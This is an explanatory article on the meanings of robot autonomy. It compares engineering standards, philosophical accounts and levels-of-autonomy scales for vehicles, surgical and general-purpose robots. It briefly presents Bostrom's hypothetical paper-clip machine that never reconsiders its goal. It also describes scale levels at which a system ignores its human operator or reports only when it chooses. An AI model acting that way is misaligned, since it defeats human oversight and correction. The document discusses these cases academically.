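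The scales for the task and its surroundings also overlap, and NIST had not decided how to classify objects that are part of both. It left several of the measurements undefined. The vocabulary has lasted better than the scoring system. SAE, an engineering standards body, reaffirmed its recommended terms, *ARP6128 Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework*, in April 2019.

### Five machines compared

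The ratings below informally apply NIST's scales to typical versions of five machines. Human independence has separate ratings for help during the job and planning beforehand, because a machine can rate high on one and low on the other.

| Machine | Human help during the job | What people settle beforehand | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm on a fixed path | Very little | Every movement | Low, but precise | Very low |
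| Same arm with camera correction | Very little | The path, apart from small corrections | Low, but precise | Low |
| Robot vacuum | Occasional rescues | The area and perhaps the schedule | Low | Moderate |
| Learned policy that folds shirts | Depends on how often it gets stuck | The goal and the training | Moderate | Low for the room, high for the shirts |
| Multi-room tidying robot | Probably frequent | The goal and some household rules | High | High |

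#### A welding arm on a fixed path

The welding arm rates very high for independence if that is judged only by how often someone has to help during the job, but it gets the lowest possible rating for planning because people did all of it. NIST would average such ratings, perhaps giving the arm a middling score for human independence. The average would hide the main disagreement, since the permissive view is based on the first rating and the strict view on the second.

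Ten years of working without help is good evidence that the arm is reliable and that the factory delivers its parts in the right place. It gives little evidence of what the arm would do if a part arrived upside down. The arm would probably go through its usual movements and weld the wrong place.

#### The same arm with a camera

A camera lets a robot arm adjust its path when a part is slightly out of position. Gammelli and colleagues still class this as automation, and include visual servoing (using camera images to correct a robot's movements) among their examples. The designers expected the parts to shift and decided in advance how the arm should respond.

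Baker and colleagues' account supports the opposite conclusion. The camera measures something outside the arm, and the software uses that measurement to give the joint controllers a new target, which is what an autonomy loop does. Under Thrun's definition, this arm is also more autonomous than the one without a camera. The difference is small, because the software can move the path only a few millimetres and can't decide to weld something else.

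#### A robot vacuum

A robot vacuum does the same job every day but may never take exactly the same route twice. Baker and colleagues say its autonomy lies in deciding when and where to clean, not in vacuuming, which an ordinary vacuum cleaner also does. If the owner sets a timer, the robot decides only where to clean.

A robot vacuum's surroundings are more varied than the welding arm's, although its mission is simple. An owner who picks up every cable and sock before the robot starts makes the environment less complex. The robot will then need fewer rescues, but its abilities haven't changed. A fair comparison of two vacuums would therefore need the same floor with the same clutter.

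#### A learned policy that folds shirts all day

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what the robot senses, and a learned policy comes from training instead of hand-written instructions. Suppose a learned policy controls a pair of arms that take crumpled shirts from a basket and fold them on a table. The robot never leaves the table and its goal never changes, so the job is repetitive by the standards of a production line.

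But each shirt arrives crumpled differently. The robot has to find a collar or sleeve, pull it free and adjust to how the rest of the cloth moves. Nobody could have specified the right movements for a particular shirt in advance. If the policy can do this without help, it has a good deal of autonomy in the strict sense, however narrow its job is and regardless of how often it succeeds.

This case also shows that NIST's scales overlap. The shirt is both the object of the mission and the part of the surroundings that varies most. An evaluator who looked only at the room would rate the environment as very simple and miss the main difficulty.

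The same job would need much less autonomy if a worker laid each shirt flat in a frame. A machine with a few hinged panels could then fold shirts of one size by repeating the same movements. It might fold as many shirts, but the worker would be doing the part that requires looking and deciding.

#### A robot that tidies several rooms

A robot that tidies a home has to recognise many kinds of objects, work out where each belongs and choose what order to work in. People may walk through while it works, and a toy it put away may be back on the floor ten minutes later. This job gets high ratings for both mission and environment.

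The robot may still get a lower rating for human independence than the welding arm, because it might ask where the scissors go or need someone to open a jammed drawer. NIST's separate scales can show that the robot attempts much more than the arm but needs more help, whereas a single ranking would have to put one above the other.

A job can cover many rooms without being demanding. Suppose 200 ornaments in a show flat always start in the same places and have to go to the same shelves. With the doors open and nobody inside, a robot could move all 200 from a stored list, using its sensors only to stay on course. The work might take all night and cover six rooms, but the robot would have less to decide than it would when handling a single crumpled shirt.

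## Whether an autonomous robot must set its own goals

A driverless taxi that crosses town without help is autonomous by ISO's definition, because it performs its intended task without human intervention. It isn't autonomous by the definition in *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), a joint standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). That definition covers only systems that can change their "intended domain of use or goal" without "external intervention, control or oversight".

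The taxi can change its lane, speed and route, but not its purpose. It would be changing its goal if it stopped carrying passengers and began delivering parcels, and its domain of use if it drove to a city where its company had never planned to operate. The company would treat either change as a serious fault, so most manufacturers try to keep this kind of autonomy out of their products.

Two other terms in the standard fit the taxi better. ISO/IEC calls a system "automated" if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions, which is close to what ISO's robotics vocabulary calls autonomy. It calls a system "heteronomous" if it operates under the constraint of outside intervention, control or oversight, as the taxi does when remote staff monitor it and can step in. ISO requires every robot to have some autonomy, so hardly anything would count as a robot if ISO used ISO/IEC's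 definition of autonomy. ISO/IEC itself defines a robot as an "automation system" and doesn't mention autonomy.

bidt points out that ISO/IEC's definition contradicts several others in which the goals are predetermined. It also asks how a system's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building the system.

The amendments so far don't resolve the conflict. Voting on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025) closed in November 2025. The draft adds terms for generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or other content, but doesn't change the definition of autonomy. ISO/IEC registered a second amendment in October 2025, but its title doesn't give its subject.

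### Giving oneself the law

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". Immanuel Kant, in a 1785 work on the foundations of morality, used it for the capacity to "give oneself the law". Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds the engineers' meaning "oddly weak" by comparison. A self-driving car has the fixed purpose of driving safely and efficiently from one place to another. Calling it autonomous means only that it can work out how to do so in the situations it meets. Totschnig's example of the philosophical sense is an agent that decides for itself to pursue knowledge or bring about justice.

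*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) distinguishes weak from strong autonomy. A system with weak autonomy chooses how to pursue goals that come from outside, while one with strong autonomy sets its own goals and values and can revise them.

Kant's requirement is stricter still. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, an autonomous will follows a universal moral law and isn't subject to outside moral laws or to its own inclinations. Someone who abandons a duty to satisfy a craving has chosen a goal but hasn't acted autonomously in Kant's sense. A robot that replaced its goal with one drawn at random could meet ISO/IEC's definition, which sets no conditions on the reasons for the change, but it would hardly have given itself a law.

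Wheeler reads self-government more loosely, taking "governing" to mean "controlling", as in the Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine. On this reading, a machine is self-governing to the extent that it controls itself or some relevant part of its activity. For example, a taxi could govern its own speed and position while people decided everything else.

### Mechanisms that nobody designed

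By the 1990s "autonomous" had become a common label in robotics and artificial intelligence, as Smithers (1997) observed in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, found two conflicting intuitions behind it. One is that an agent loses autonomy when its surroundings dictate what it does, as when an ant turns whenever it meets a pebble. The other is that an agent following a plan laid down in advance, such as a robot with a detailed stored plan, is a mere puppet.

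Boden reconciled the two by treating autonomy as a matter of degree along three dimensions. An agent has more autonomy if its past experience shapes its responses, if its control mechanisms developed by themselves instead of coming from a designer, and if it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them.

Boden's example of mechanisms that develop by themselves is a simulated insect-like robot whose control network evolved over many generations. If the robot's task didn't require whiskers, the network could lose its connections to them, and the eyes could take over the spare units. Nobody planned that arrangement, but the researchers chose the task to which the network adapted. A robot can therefore develop much of its own control system without setting its own goal.

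### If people gave a robot its goals

Some people would deny that any robot can be autonomous, however little help it needs. They could argue that an autonomous agent acts on its own goals, and that a goal someone else supplied isn't the agent's own. People supply every robot's goals by programming them, rewarding certain behaviour in training or giving orders.

Hakli and Mäkelä present a strong version of this argument in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They use the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy, in which an agent's history matters as well as its abilities. They conclude that even a robot with all the capacities usually required of a moral agent would lack autonomy, because it was engineered.

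Whether a goal is an agent's own might depend on how the agent acquired it. Suppose someone secretly altered a gardener's brain overnight so that she woke up caring only about chess. She might plan her games brilliantly and have no regrets, but many people would hesitate to call the new ambition hers. If Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is right, none of a robot's goals are its own either, because others put them there.

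One reply is that human goals have outside causes too, such as genes, parents and teachers. If any outside cause disqualifies a goal, people aren't autonomous either. Kim and colleagues mention Friedrich Nietzsche's view that people are autonomous only if they cause themselves. Arguably nobody meets that condition, since every event has earlier causes. Defenders of the argument therefore have to explain why goals set by engineers are different. They might say that engineers choose a robot's goals deliberately, but some parents also deliberately instil ambitions in their children.

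Kim and colleagues compare robots with a child grounded by her parents. The child has lost some independence, but she can still think and form goals. This shows that an agent can be under someone else's control and keep some autonomy. But it doesn't fully answer Hakli and Mäkelä, because the child had her own goals before her parents intervened, while the robot had none until its engineers supplied them.

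A more promising difference between people and taxis is what they can do with the goals they receive. On some of the accounts of human autonomy that Kim and colleagues review, people are autonomous if they can endorse or reject their desires, wherever those came from, or revise their decisions through moral reasoning. A woman whose parents raised her to be a doctor can ask whether she wants to be one, and leave medicine if she doesn't, but a driverless taxi lacks strong autonomy because it can't ask whether carrying passengers is worth doing, whoever supplied that goal. A robot that could ask such a question would be a harder case, and Hakli and Mäkelä's argument would still count against its autonomy.

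Goals might also belong to an agent if they help keep its body working. An animal looks for food because it will die otherwise. A robot vacuum returns to its dock when its battery is low, but running flat does it little harm. Even if the vacuum had to stay charged to survive, only staying charged would become its own goal, and cleaning the floor would still be its owner's.

### Choosing sub-goals

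Another reply is that a robot still directs itself to some extent even though people set its final goal. A self-driving taxi that decides to overtake a van has set itself a small goal, and in this sense any robot that plans sets some of its own goals. A definition that requires a robot to set its own goals therefore has to specify which ones.

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, Dennis (2020) imagines an AI system whose permanent purpose is to serve humanity. It makes paper clips until it judges that there are enough, then turns to something else. Dennis expects that Totschnig would still deny that it is fully autonomous, because its overall purpose never changes. But the system would take up and drop so many projects that many lay people would call it fully autonomous, and Dennis doesn't think they would obviously be wrong.

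This example suggests that the breadth of a fixed goal matters as much as who set it. A machine told to "serve humanity" has far more to decide for itself than one told to "take this passenger to the station".

### Whether a machine would change its final goal

Even a machine that could change its final goal might never do so. According to what Totschnig calls the "finality argument", a rational agent judges every action by whether it serves its current final goal. Abandoning that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent would always have a reason to keep it. Nick Bostrom, who accepts the argument, imagines a vastly intelligent machine that has the goal of making paper clips and turns the whole universe into them without ever reconsidering that goal.

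People sometimes change what they live for, as when a political campaigner gives up her cause to focus on her family. Supporters of the finality argument reply that evolution left people with a muddle of instincts and social influences, so these people never had a truly final goal to change. Totschnig finds this reply plausible up to a point.

Totschnig's main objection is that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world. A paper-clip machine would have to decide whether an object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. As the machine learns more, its answer may change, and its goal may change too. Totschnig also argues that greater understanding could lead the machine to stop regarding the goal as valid.

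These two claims don't support strong autonomy equally well. If a household robot learns that "clear the rubbish" doesn't include today's newspaper, it has arguably just understood its owner's goal better. To show strong autonomy, it would have to conclude that clearing rubbish wasn't worth doing.

Dennis objects to the finality argument on other grounds. No agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly, so an agent might change its goal by accident. Such a change would not involve self-government. Dennis also notes that an AI system may settle for an action that is good enough, or avoid a risky one, instead of always choosing the one with the highest expected value. Such a system might change its goal on purpose.

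Totschnig claims only that a fully autonomous machine is possible in principle, not that anyone can build one today. Segerdahl (2022) objects that participants in the debate try to replace an image of today's machines with an image of human intelligence. He thinks they should instead ask whether projecting any human self-image onto future AI is a meaningful aim.

### A robot that wanders

A robot can work without human help and have no goal, not even one that a person gave it. Kim and colleagues describe a "wandering" robot that moves around its surroundings arbitrarily. Nobody steers it, so it has full operational autonomy. But if it has no internal representation of a purpose, it lacks what they call intentional autonomy, the degree to which a robot is involved in its own behaviour in a goal-oriented way while it runs.

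Intentional autonomy requires a robot to be directed towards a goal and to "know" it, in the limited sense of representing it internally. It doesn't require self-awareness. A robot that assesses the state of a game and picks the move most likely to win has a lot of intentional autonomy, even though people chose the game. Kim and colleagues describe such goals as internal and not externally imposed, which is confusing, since a person may well have supplied them. Their definition depends on whether the robot uses the goal to guide its behaviour.

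The wandering robot's developers suggested that researchers could use such a robot, instead of one that navigates autonomously, for several kinds of study in everyday settings. The robot's purpose came entirely from the researchers, but it might still be autonomous by ISO's definition if wandering was its intended task and it used its sensors to wander.

Intentional autonomy is harder to identify in other machines. A thermostat stores a target temperature and acts to reach it, so it may have a little intentional autonomy. A neural network trained to fold shirts may behave as if it had a goal without containing anything an engineer could identify as a representation of that goal. This may be why the idea is rare in research on human-robot interaction. Only three of the 235 definitions of autonomy that Kim and colleagues found were of this kind.

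### Behavioural and decisional autonomy

Weak autonomy covers a wide range of machines. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) divides it by how much designers leave undecided. It classes a driverless underground train as automated because the train only carries out predetermined sequences of actions. At the lowest level of autonomy, a system finds the best way to do an assigned task. It might use reinforcement learning, trying different actions and learning which ones earn a reward that a developer or user has defined.

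A more advanced system also sets its own sub-goals. At the highest level, the system's only assignment is to learn as much as possible. It discovers new goals by following signals such as novelty or improvement in its own skills. Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from most practical robotics, because people usually build a robot for a particular purpose.

A system has decisional autonomy if its designers' constraints are only general rules of thumb, which leave open what goals it will set itself and what skills it will acquire. If the constraints determine the content of what it does, it has at most behavioural autonomy.

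A household robot that is assigned to clear the table and learns by trial and error how to grip the cups has behavioural autonomy. Now suppose its designers gave it a general rule to practise whatever it was getting better at. It spends an afternoon learning to open drawers and later uses the skill to put away the cutlery. This robot has decisional autonomy, because nobody told it to learn to open drawers, but people still chose the rule and the final task. In a footnote, van Lier and colleagues reserve the setting of final goals for "human or full autonomy".

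The boundary between choosing a method and setting a goal is not sharp. A robot that learns by trial and error may clear the table in a way its designers never imagined, and people could disagree about whether it has found a new method or a new sub-goal. ISO/IEC's definition doesn't specify whether changing a sub-goal counts as changing a goal. Terms also vary between papers. Kim and colleagues use "decisional autonomy" for a robot's ability to make decisions in general, which would include a self-driving taxi's decision to overtake.

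### Using each sense, and confusing them

Weak autonomy is usually the more useful idea for someone buying or testing a robot. A buyer wants to know what the robot can do alone and how often it will need help, and a test can show both. Intentional autonomy helps people predict a robot's movements. A robot trying to reach the door will probably go round a chair in its way, but it is hard to predict where a wandering robot will go next.

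Strong autonomy matters for questions about moral responsibility and for identifying systems that might redirect themselves. A regulator could reasonably require extra safeguards for a robot that can change its own domain of use, even if the robot rarely does so. ISO/IEC's definition is much less informative for everyday robots, because neither a robot vacuum nor a driverless taxi meets it.

Writers cause problems when they switch between senses of "autonomy" without noticing. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) warn that describing technical functions in human terms can lead people to treat robots as if they might be responsible for what they do. They think this confuses a factual description of a machine with the normative meaning autonomy has in human life.

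For example, someone might argue that a taxi was driving autonomously when it hit a cyclist, that autonomous agents are responsible for their actions, and that the taxi is therefore responsible. The argument fails because "autonomous" has a different meaning in each premise. The taxi drove without human help, but people at the company chose its purpose and decided that it was ready for public roads.

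People can set a robot's goals without supervising it. For example, a person can decide what a robot is for and then leave it to work alone for a week.

Forecasts can also confuse the two senses by treating greater independence as progress towards self-chosen goals. Yamada, and van Lier and colleagues, describe a range from pursuing assigned goals to setting one's own, but a robot doesn't move along it just by needing less help. A robot vacuum that needs rescuing once a year instead of once a week is no closer to setting its own goals, and a robot that set all its own goals might still need help often.

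## Scales of robot autonomy and the case against them

Most scales of robot autonomy take the robot's overall goal as given and measure one aspect of how person and machine divide the work, such as who makes the decisions, who takes over after a failure, or how long the robot runs between interventions. Level 3 on one scale may therefore have little in common with level 3 on another.

### Ten levels of decision-making

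Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in their report on undersea robots. It concerns how a person and a computer settle on an action. People now often cite the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave. In shortened form, it runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
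| 1 | Offers no help, so the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
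| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Suppose an undersea robot gets a cable tangled round its arm and works out that it could cut itself free. At level 4 it only suggests the cut. At level 5 it waits for the operator's approval, and at level 6 it cuts the cable after, say, 30 seconds unless the operator objects. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters most when the connection fails or the operator is away, because the robot will cut the cable without a response only at level 6.

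Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the robot reports. Switching off a robot's routine notifications could move it from level 7 to level 8 without changing anything it does under water. A robot could also reach level 10 even if it cut the wrong cable every time, because the scale doesn't require good decisions.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that the ten levels mainly describe choosing an action. Their model divides a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

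For example, a pipe-repair robot might film a pipe and mark the likely cracks, let an engineer decide which ones to repair, and then weld those without help. Its automation is high for filming and welding but low for the decision. On the ten-level scale it would be at about level 3 because it narrows the engineer's options to a few, even though it does all the physical work.

Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Designers should first consider the likely effects on people, including their workload, their awareness of what is going on, overreliance and loss of skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. The effects on people come first because automation changes their work as well as reducing it. For example, an engineer who used to search hours of video for cracks in a pipe now checks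 a list of cracks marked by software, and may never look at the stretch of pipe where the software missed one.

### Ten levels for service robots

Beer and colleagues designed their ten levels for robots that help people at home or at work. They rank robots by who does the sensing, planning and acting.

| Level | Name | How person and robot divide the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual | The person does everything |
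| 2 | Teleoperation | The person senses and plans, and the robot helps to carry out actions |
| 3 | Assisted teleoperation | The person steers, but the robot may step in, for example to avoid an obstacle |
| 4 | Batch processing | The person makes the plan and the robot carries it out |
| 5 | Decision support | Both work on plans, the person chooses one and the robot carries it out |
| 6 | Shared control with human initiative | The robot does the task, and the person may step in with new goals or plans |
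| 7 | Shared control with robot initiative | The robot does the task and asks for help when it has difficulty |
| 8 | Executive control | The person gives an abstract goal and the robot does the rest |
| 9 | Supervisory control | The robot does everything, but the person watches continuously and can override it |
| 10 | Full autonomy | The robot does everything without human intervention |

A welding arm that follows a fixed path fits level 4 because people made the plan and the arm carries it out. A tidying robot that asks where the scissors go fits level 7, even if it needs far more help than the arm.

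The order of the top levels is less obvious. Level 9 ranks above level 8 because the robot does more of the planning, but it may take more of the person's time. The person watches throughout at level 9, but could name a goal and leave at level 8. Some of the names also differ from common usage. At levels 6 and 7 the robot does the moment-to-moment work and the person steps in occasionally, which many engineers would call supervisory control.

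### SAE's levels for road vehicles

The standard scale for road vehicles is SAE International's *J3016* (2021). It ranks systems by how much of the driving task they perform. This task includes steering, controlling speed, noticing and responding to things on the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and deciding when to travel, so a passenger can make those choices without lowering the level.

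A system's level also depends on its operating domain, which is the set of conditions it is designed to work in. It depends, too, on the "fallback", the response when the system fails or the vehicle leaves that domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition".

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
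|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Suppose a level 3 system is driving in a motorway traffic jam and reaches a crash scene that it can't handle. It signals the person in the driver's seat to take over, and keeps driving for at least several seconds to give them time. If a level 4 taxi develops a fault, it has to deal with it itself, for example by turning on its hazard lights, pulling over, parking and calling for help.

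Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the operating domain, so a taxi that works in only one city stays at level 4 however well it drives there. Remote assistance doesn't lower its level, because SAE International treats the remote assistant as an adviser to the system, not a driver. But if a remote worker has to be ready to take over the driving, the system is only at level 3, even with nobody in the driver's seat.

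SAE International assigns levels by the roles that designers intend for the human and the system, not by what happens on the road. A driver who falls asleep while using a level 2 system is still the driver, and the system is still at level 2. Two cars could therefore make the same trip in the same way, one at level 2 and the other at level 4. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know what each manufacturer designed its system to do and what it told users to do.

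The levels apply to the feature in use, so one car can have level 1 cruise control and a level 3 system for traffic jams. The scale has no half-steps. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, told the SAE magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that there was "no such thing as Level 2-Plus". She also called the scale a convention that "could be other than it is".

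SAE International's April 2021 edition was still the most recent in July 2026, but a revision is under way. ISO publishes a technically equivalent document, and work on its successor began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project listing from DIN, the German standards body.

### Why SAE avoids "autonomous"

J3016 lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term, one to avoid. One reason, according to ANSI (2018), the US standards institute, is that even a highly independent vehicle may depend on communication and cooperation with others. Nicols, an engineer, told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022) that the word can also suggest that a vehicle governs itself. Usage also varies. Some people call only level 5 vehicles autonomous, while some US state laws have applied the word to roughly level 3 and above.

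The objection about self-government uses "autonomous" in the strong sense, in which a machine sets its own goals. Under the objection about cooperation, a taxi that relied on traffic data from other cars would not count as autonomous, even if no person ever helped it. ISO's robotics vocabulary uses neither test, so robot engineers can call a driverless taxi autonomous when car engineers would call it only "automated".

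### Levels for surgical robots

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots in *Science Robotics* in 2017. At level 0, the robot only follows the surgeon's movements. At level 1, it assists while the surgeon keeps continuous control, for example by physically guiding an instrument away from a forbidden area. At level 2, the surgeon hands over a specific task, such as a row of stitches, and watches the robot do it.

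A level 3 surgical robot works out how to do the task, but the surgeon chooses or approves the strategy before the robot acts. A level 4 robot can make medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and a level 5 robot could perform an entire operation without a doctor. Level 3 means something different in a car, where the person may only have to respond if the system asks for help.

Most approved devices are near the bottom of the scale. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Audrey Lee and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. They placed 86% at level 1, 6% at level 3, and the rest at level 2. Their scale was similar to Yang's but started at level 1, so it had no separate level for robots that only copy the surgeon's hand movements. Each type of device counts once in these percentages, however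 often surgeons use it.

### A ladder for general-purpose robots

The scales for cars and surgery each cover one kind of work. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the AEI Team, presents a six-level scale for robots that might do many kinds of work. Each level describes both what the robot can do and what people still have to do.

At L0 a person controls every movement. At L1 the robot performs single skills, such as gripping an object or replaying a recorded path, and a person decides which comes next. At L2 the robot completes one predefined task in a controlled setting while someone watches, ready to take over immediately. At L3 the robot understands ordinary language and can do jobs with several steps under moderately varied conditions. Nobody has to watch it continuously, but someone must provide help within a set time when the robot requests it.

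An L4 robot completes long jobs, checks its own results and recovers from routine failures. It needs no help on site, but people still assign its missions and handle exceptions remotely. An L5 robot could work almost anywhere, and people would only tell it their goals and preferences.

In the research it surveyed, the AEI Team found no evidence of sustained, unattended L4 operation across a broad domain with explicit validation. Most demonstrations involved a limited set of tasks, a short deployment or a controlled environment.

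Driverless taxis are consistent with this, because they can reach SAE's level 4 by doing one job in one area. Some other robots also work at scale on narrow jobs. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, cite a report by Diligent Robotics of more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries, but that total doesn't show how often hospital staff had to help. A company might also have better unpublished evidence, which a survey of research would miss.

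### One warehouse robot on three scales

Suppose a wheeled warehouse robot with one arm fetches boxes. The warehouse's computer sends it orders, and the robot chooses its own route and grip. Nobody watches it. About every four hours it fails to pick up a box and alerts a remote worker, who shows it another place to grip.

On Beer and colleagues' scale, this robot is at level 7 because it does the task and asks for help when it has difficulty. On the 2026 ladder, its abilities put it at L2 because it does one predefined task in a controlled building and doesn't understand ordinary language. But L2 requires someone to watch constantly, and the remote worker's role is closer to L3.

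Other scales rank robots by the time between interventions. No-Till Farmer, a farming magazine, describes one that Girish Chowdhary, Chinmay Soman and Katherine Driggs-Campbell devised for robots in general, with farm robots as the main example. People intervene about every five minutes at level 1 and about every hour at level 2. The interval can reach eight hours at level 3 and three days at level 4. It is longer still at level 5, where robots also learn from experience. By this measure, the warehouse robot is at level 3.

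The table compares it with two other imaginary robots. The ratings are informal, and those on the time-based scale consider only the interval.

| Robot | Beer and colleagues' scale | 2026 ladder | Time-based scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot that needs help every four hours | 7 | L2 by ability, L3 by human role | 3 |
| The same robot with a better gripper, which needs help every two days | 7 | L2 by ability, L3 by human role | 4 |
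| Household robot that follows spoken requests but asks for help every five minutes | 7 | L3 | 1 |

The better gripper makes a large practical difference, but it changes the result on only one scale. No one could write a reliable table for converting between the scales, because they rank the same robots differently. The household robot ranks above the warehouse robot in ability on the 2026 ladder, below it on the time-based scale, and equal to it on Beer and colleagues' scale. J3016 wouldn't rate either robot, since it covers only vehicles on public roads.

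### One number for several functions

A single autonomy level can hide which parts of a job the machine does. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, objected in 2012 that a system can be at several levels at once, because a person may handle some functions while a computer handles others. It recommended that the department stop using levels and instead set out which decisions and responsibilities belong to people and which to computers. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues agreed in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), where the first myth they reject is that autonomy has only one dimension.

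Airlines found the same problem in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 report on how pilots use automated flight systems. Several airlines had begun with strict definitions of levels but concluded that these assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many ways, and no single ranking fits them all. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

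Oil drilling engineers had a similar reaction. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop at which Clinton Chapman of Schlumberger, a drilling services company, presented two scales, including Sheridan and Verplank's. A group of specialists had been discussing such levels for five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone there found the idea useful, and nobody said yes.

One reply is to use several numbers, as the four-stage model already does. NIST's ALFUS framework also rates the mission and the environment separately from human independence. Another reply is to rate functions instead of whole machines. In *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos give the example of a car that drives itself while its passengers choose the radio station. They would call the driving autonomous but not the car as a whole.

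Jamieson and Skraaning think that adding more scales creates its own problem, because if every combination of functions needs its own description, the result may be accurate but no longer gives designers general rules to apply to a new machine. This matters less to someone who only wants to know what an existing robot does. A buyer of the pipe-repair robot, for example, would still learn more from four ratings than from one.

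Jamieson and Skraaning also criticise SAE's scale for leaving out automatic emergency braking. SAE excludes such features because they act only for a moment and don't change who is driving. That is a reasonable way to classify drivers' roles, but two level 0 cars can differ in whether they brake automatically for a pedestrian.

### Autonomy that changes with the task and the moment

A robot can also change levels during the day, and giving such a robot one permanent level would be misleading. Tau's cleaning humanoid, for example, changes levels when it switches from vacuuming to folding laundry. The Defense Science Board likewise noted that the best division of work may change between phases of a mission.

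Defenders of levels can apply them to something narrower than a whole robot. SAE International rates the feature in use at a given moment. Eide and Holt go further by proposing an authorisation scheme that assigns each level to one robot doing one class of task at one site. A robot could have a high level for moving goods in a warehouse and a lower one for the same work in a care home. If it later failed to meet the conditions of its authorisation, it would automatically drop a level.

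This deals with most of the objection, but a household robot that does 30 kinds of task might need 30 levels, which is much less convenient than one number on the box. Eide and Holt's levels also describe what a robot is allowed to do rather than how capable it is, so a robot with a low level might be very capable but new to the site. Their proposal is untested.

Even a level for a single task can cover a wide range. One of Kugele and colleagues' four levels is for machines that need a person's input from time to time. They point out that it includes both a machine that needs input every other minute and one that needs it every million minutes, or almost two years. They suggest also considering the share of time the machine works without input.

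### Whether a higher level is better

Numbered levels can make the highest level look like the goal. The AEI Team calls L5 the "ultimate aspiration" of its field, and No-Till Farmer quotes a prediction by Chowdhary and colleagues that most autonomous robots will progress through the group's levels as they mature. Bradshaw and colleagues counted the belief that full autonomy is always desirable as one of their seven myths. They also objected to basing development plans for autonomous systems on levels.

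A higher level of autonomy can easily be a worse choice. Suppose a hospital must choose between two robots that hand instruments to surgeons. One waits for a nod, and the other acts on its own prediction and is wrong one time in fifty. The second ranks higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the surgeons may well prefer the first.

Supporters can reply that a scale doesn't have to recommend its top level. SAE International describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". Beer and colleagues advise designers to choose a level that suits the task, considering how critical the task is, who is accountable and how complex the environment is.

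Eide and Holt build limits into their scale, which runs from A0 for teleoperation to A5 for "open autonomy". A robot that physically assists people can't go above A2 and needs live supervision. The limit for clinical work is A1. They provide no way to qualify for A5 because they think the available evidence can't support it.

These replies show that levels don't logically imply that higher is better, but buyers, journalists and investors may keep reading them that way. A company that advertises "level 4" usually wants customers to think it is better than level 3. Limits like Eide and Holt's are more likely to work than a disclaimer, because a company can't ignore them and still get its robot authorised.

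### What levels predict about people

Researchers also disagree about whether levels can help predict how well people will work with a machine. David Kaber reviewed the criticisms in a 2018 article and called for more detailed research rather than abandoning levels. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) argued again that designers need descriptions of how people respond to different levels. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises the 2018 article and several published responses.

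Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the existing evidence mostly comes from artificial tasks. They examined a 2014 review by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments and found consistent effects of automation on performance and workload. Only four of the 18 had participants who weren't students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task unrelated to their expertise.

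Jamieson and Skraaning added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators to these four and compared the degree of automation with performance on the main task when everything worked normally. Three of the five studies, including their own, showed no relationship. Performance improved with more automation in one of the remaining two and got worse in the other. Five studies are too few to show that levels never matter in skilled work, but on this evidence designers have little reason to rely on a general rule.

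Kaber defended levels as convenient and argued that researchers have nothing better to offer, so it would be a mistake to discard what is useful in them along with their flaws. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the idea was 65 years old, and that a theory with poor predictions doesn't deserve to survive just because it has no replacement. They accepted that levels might give useful predictions for simple work, such as tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

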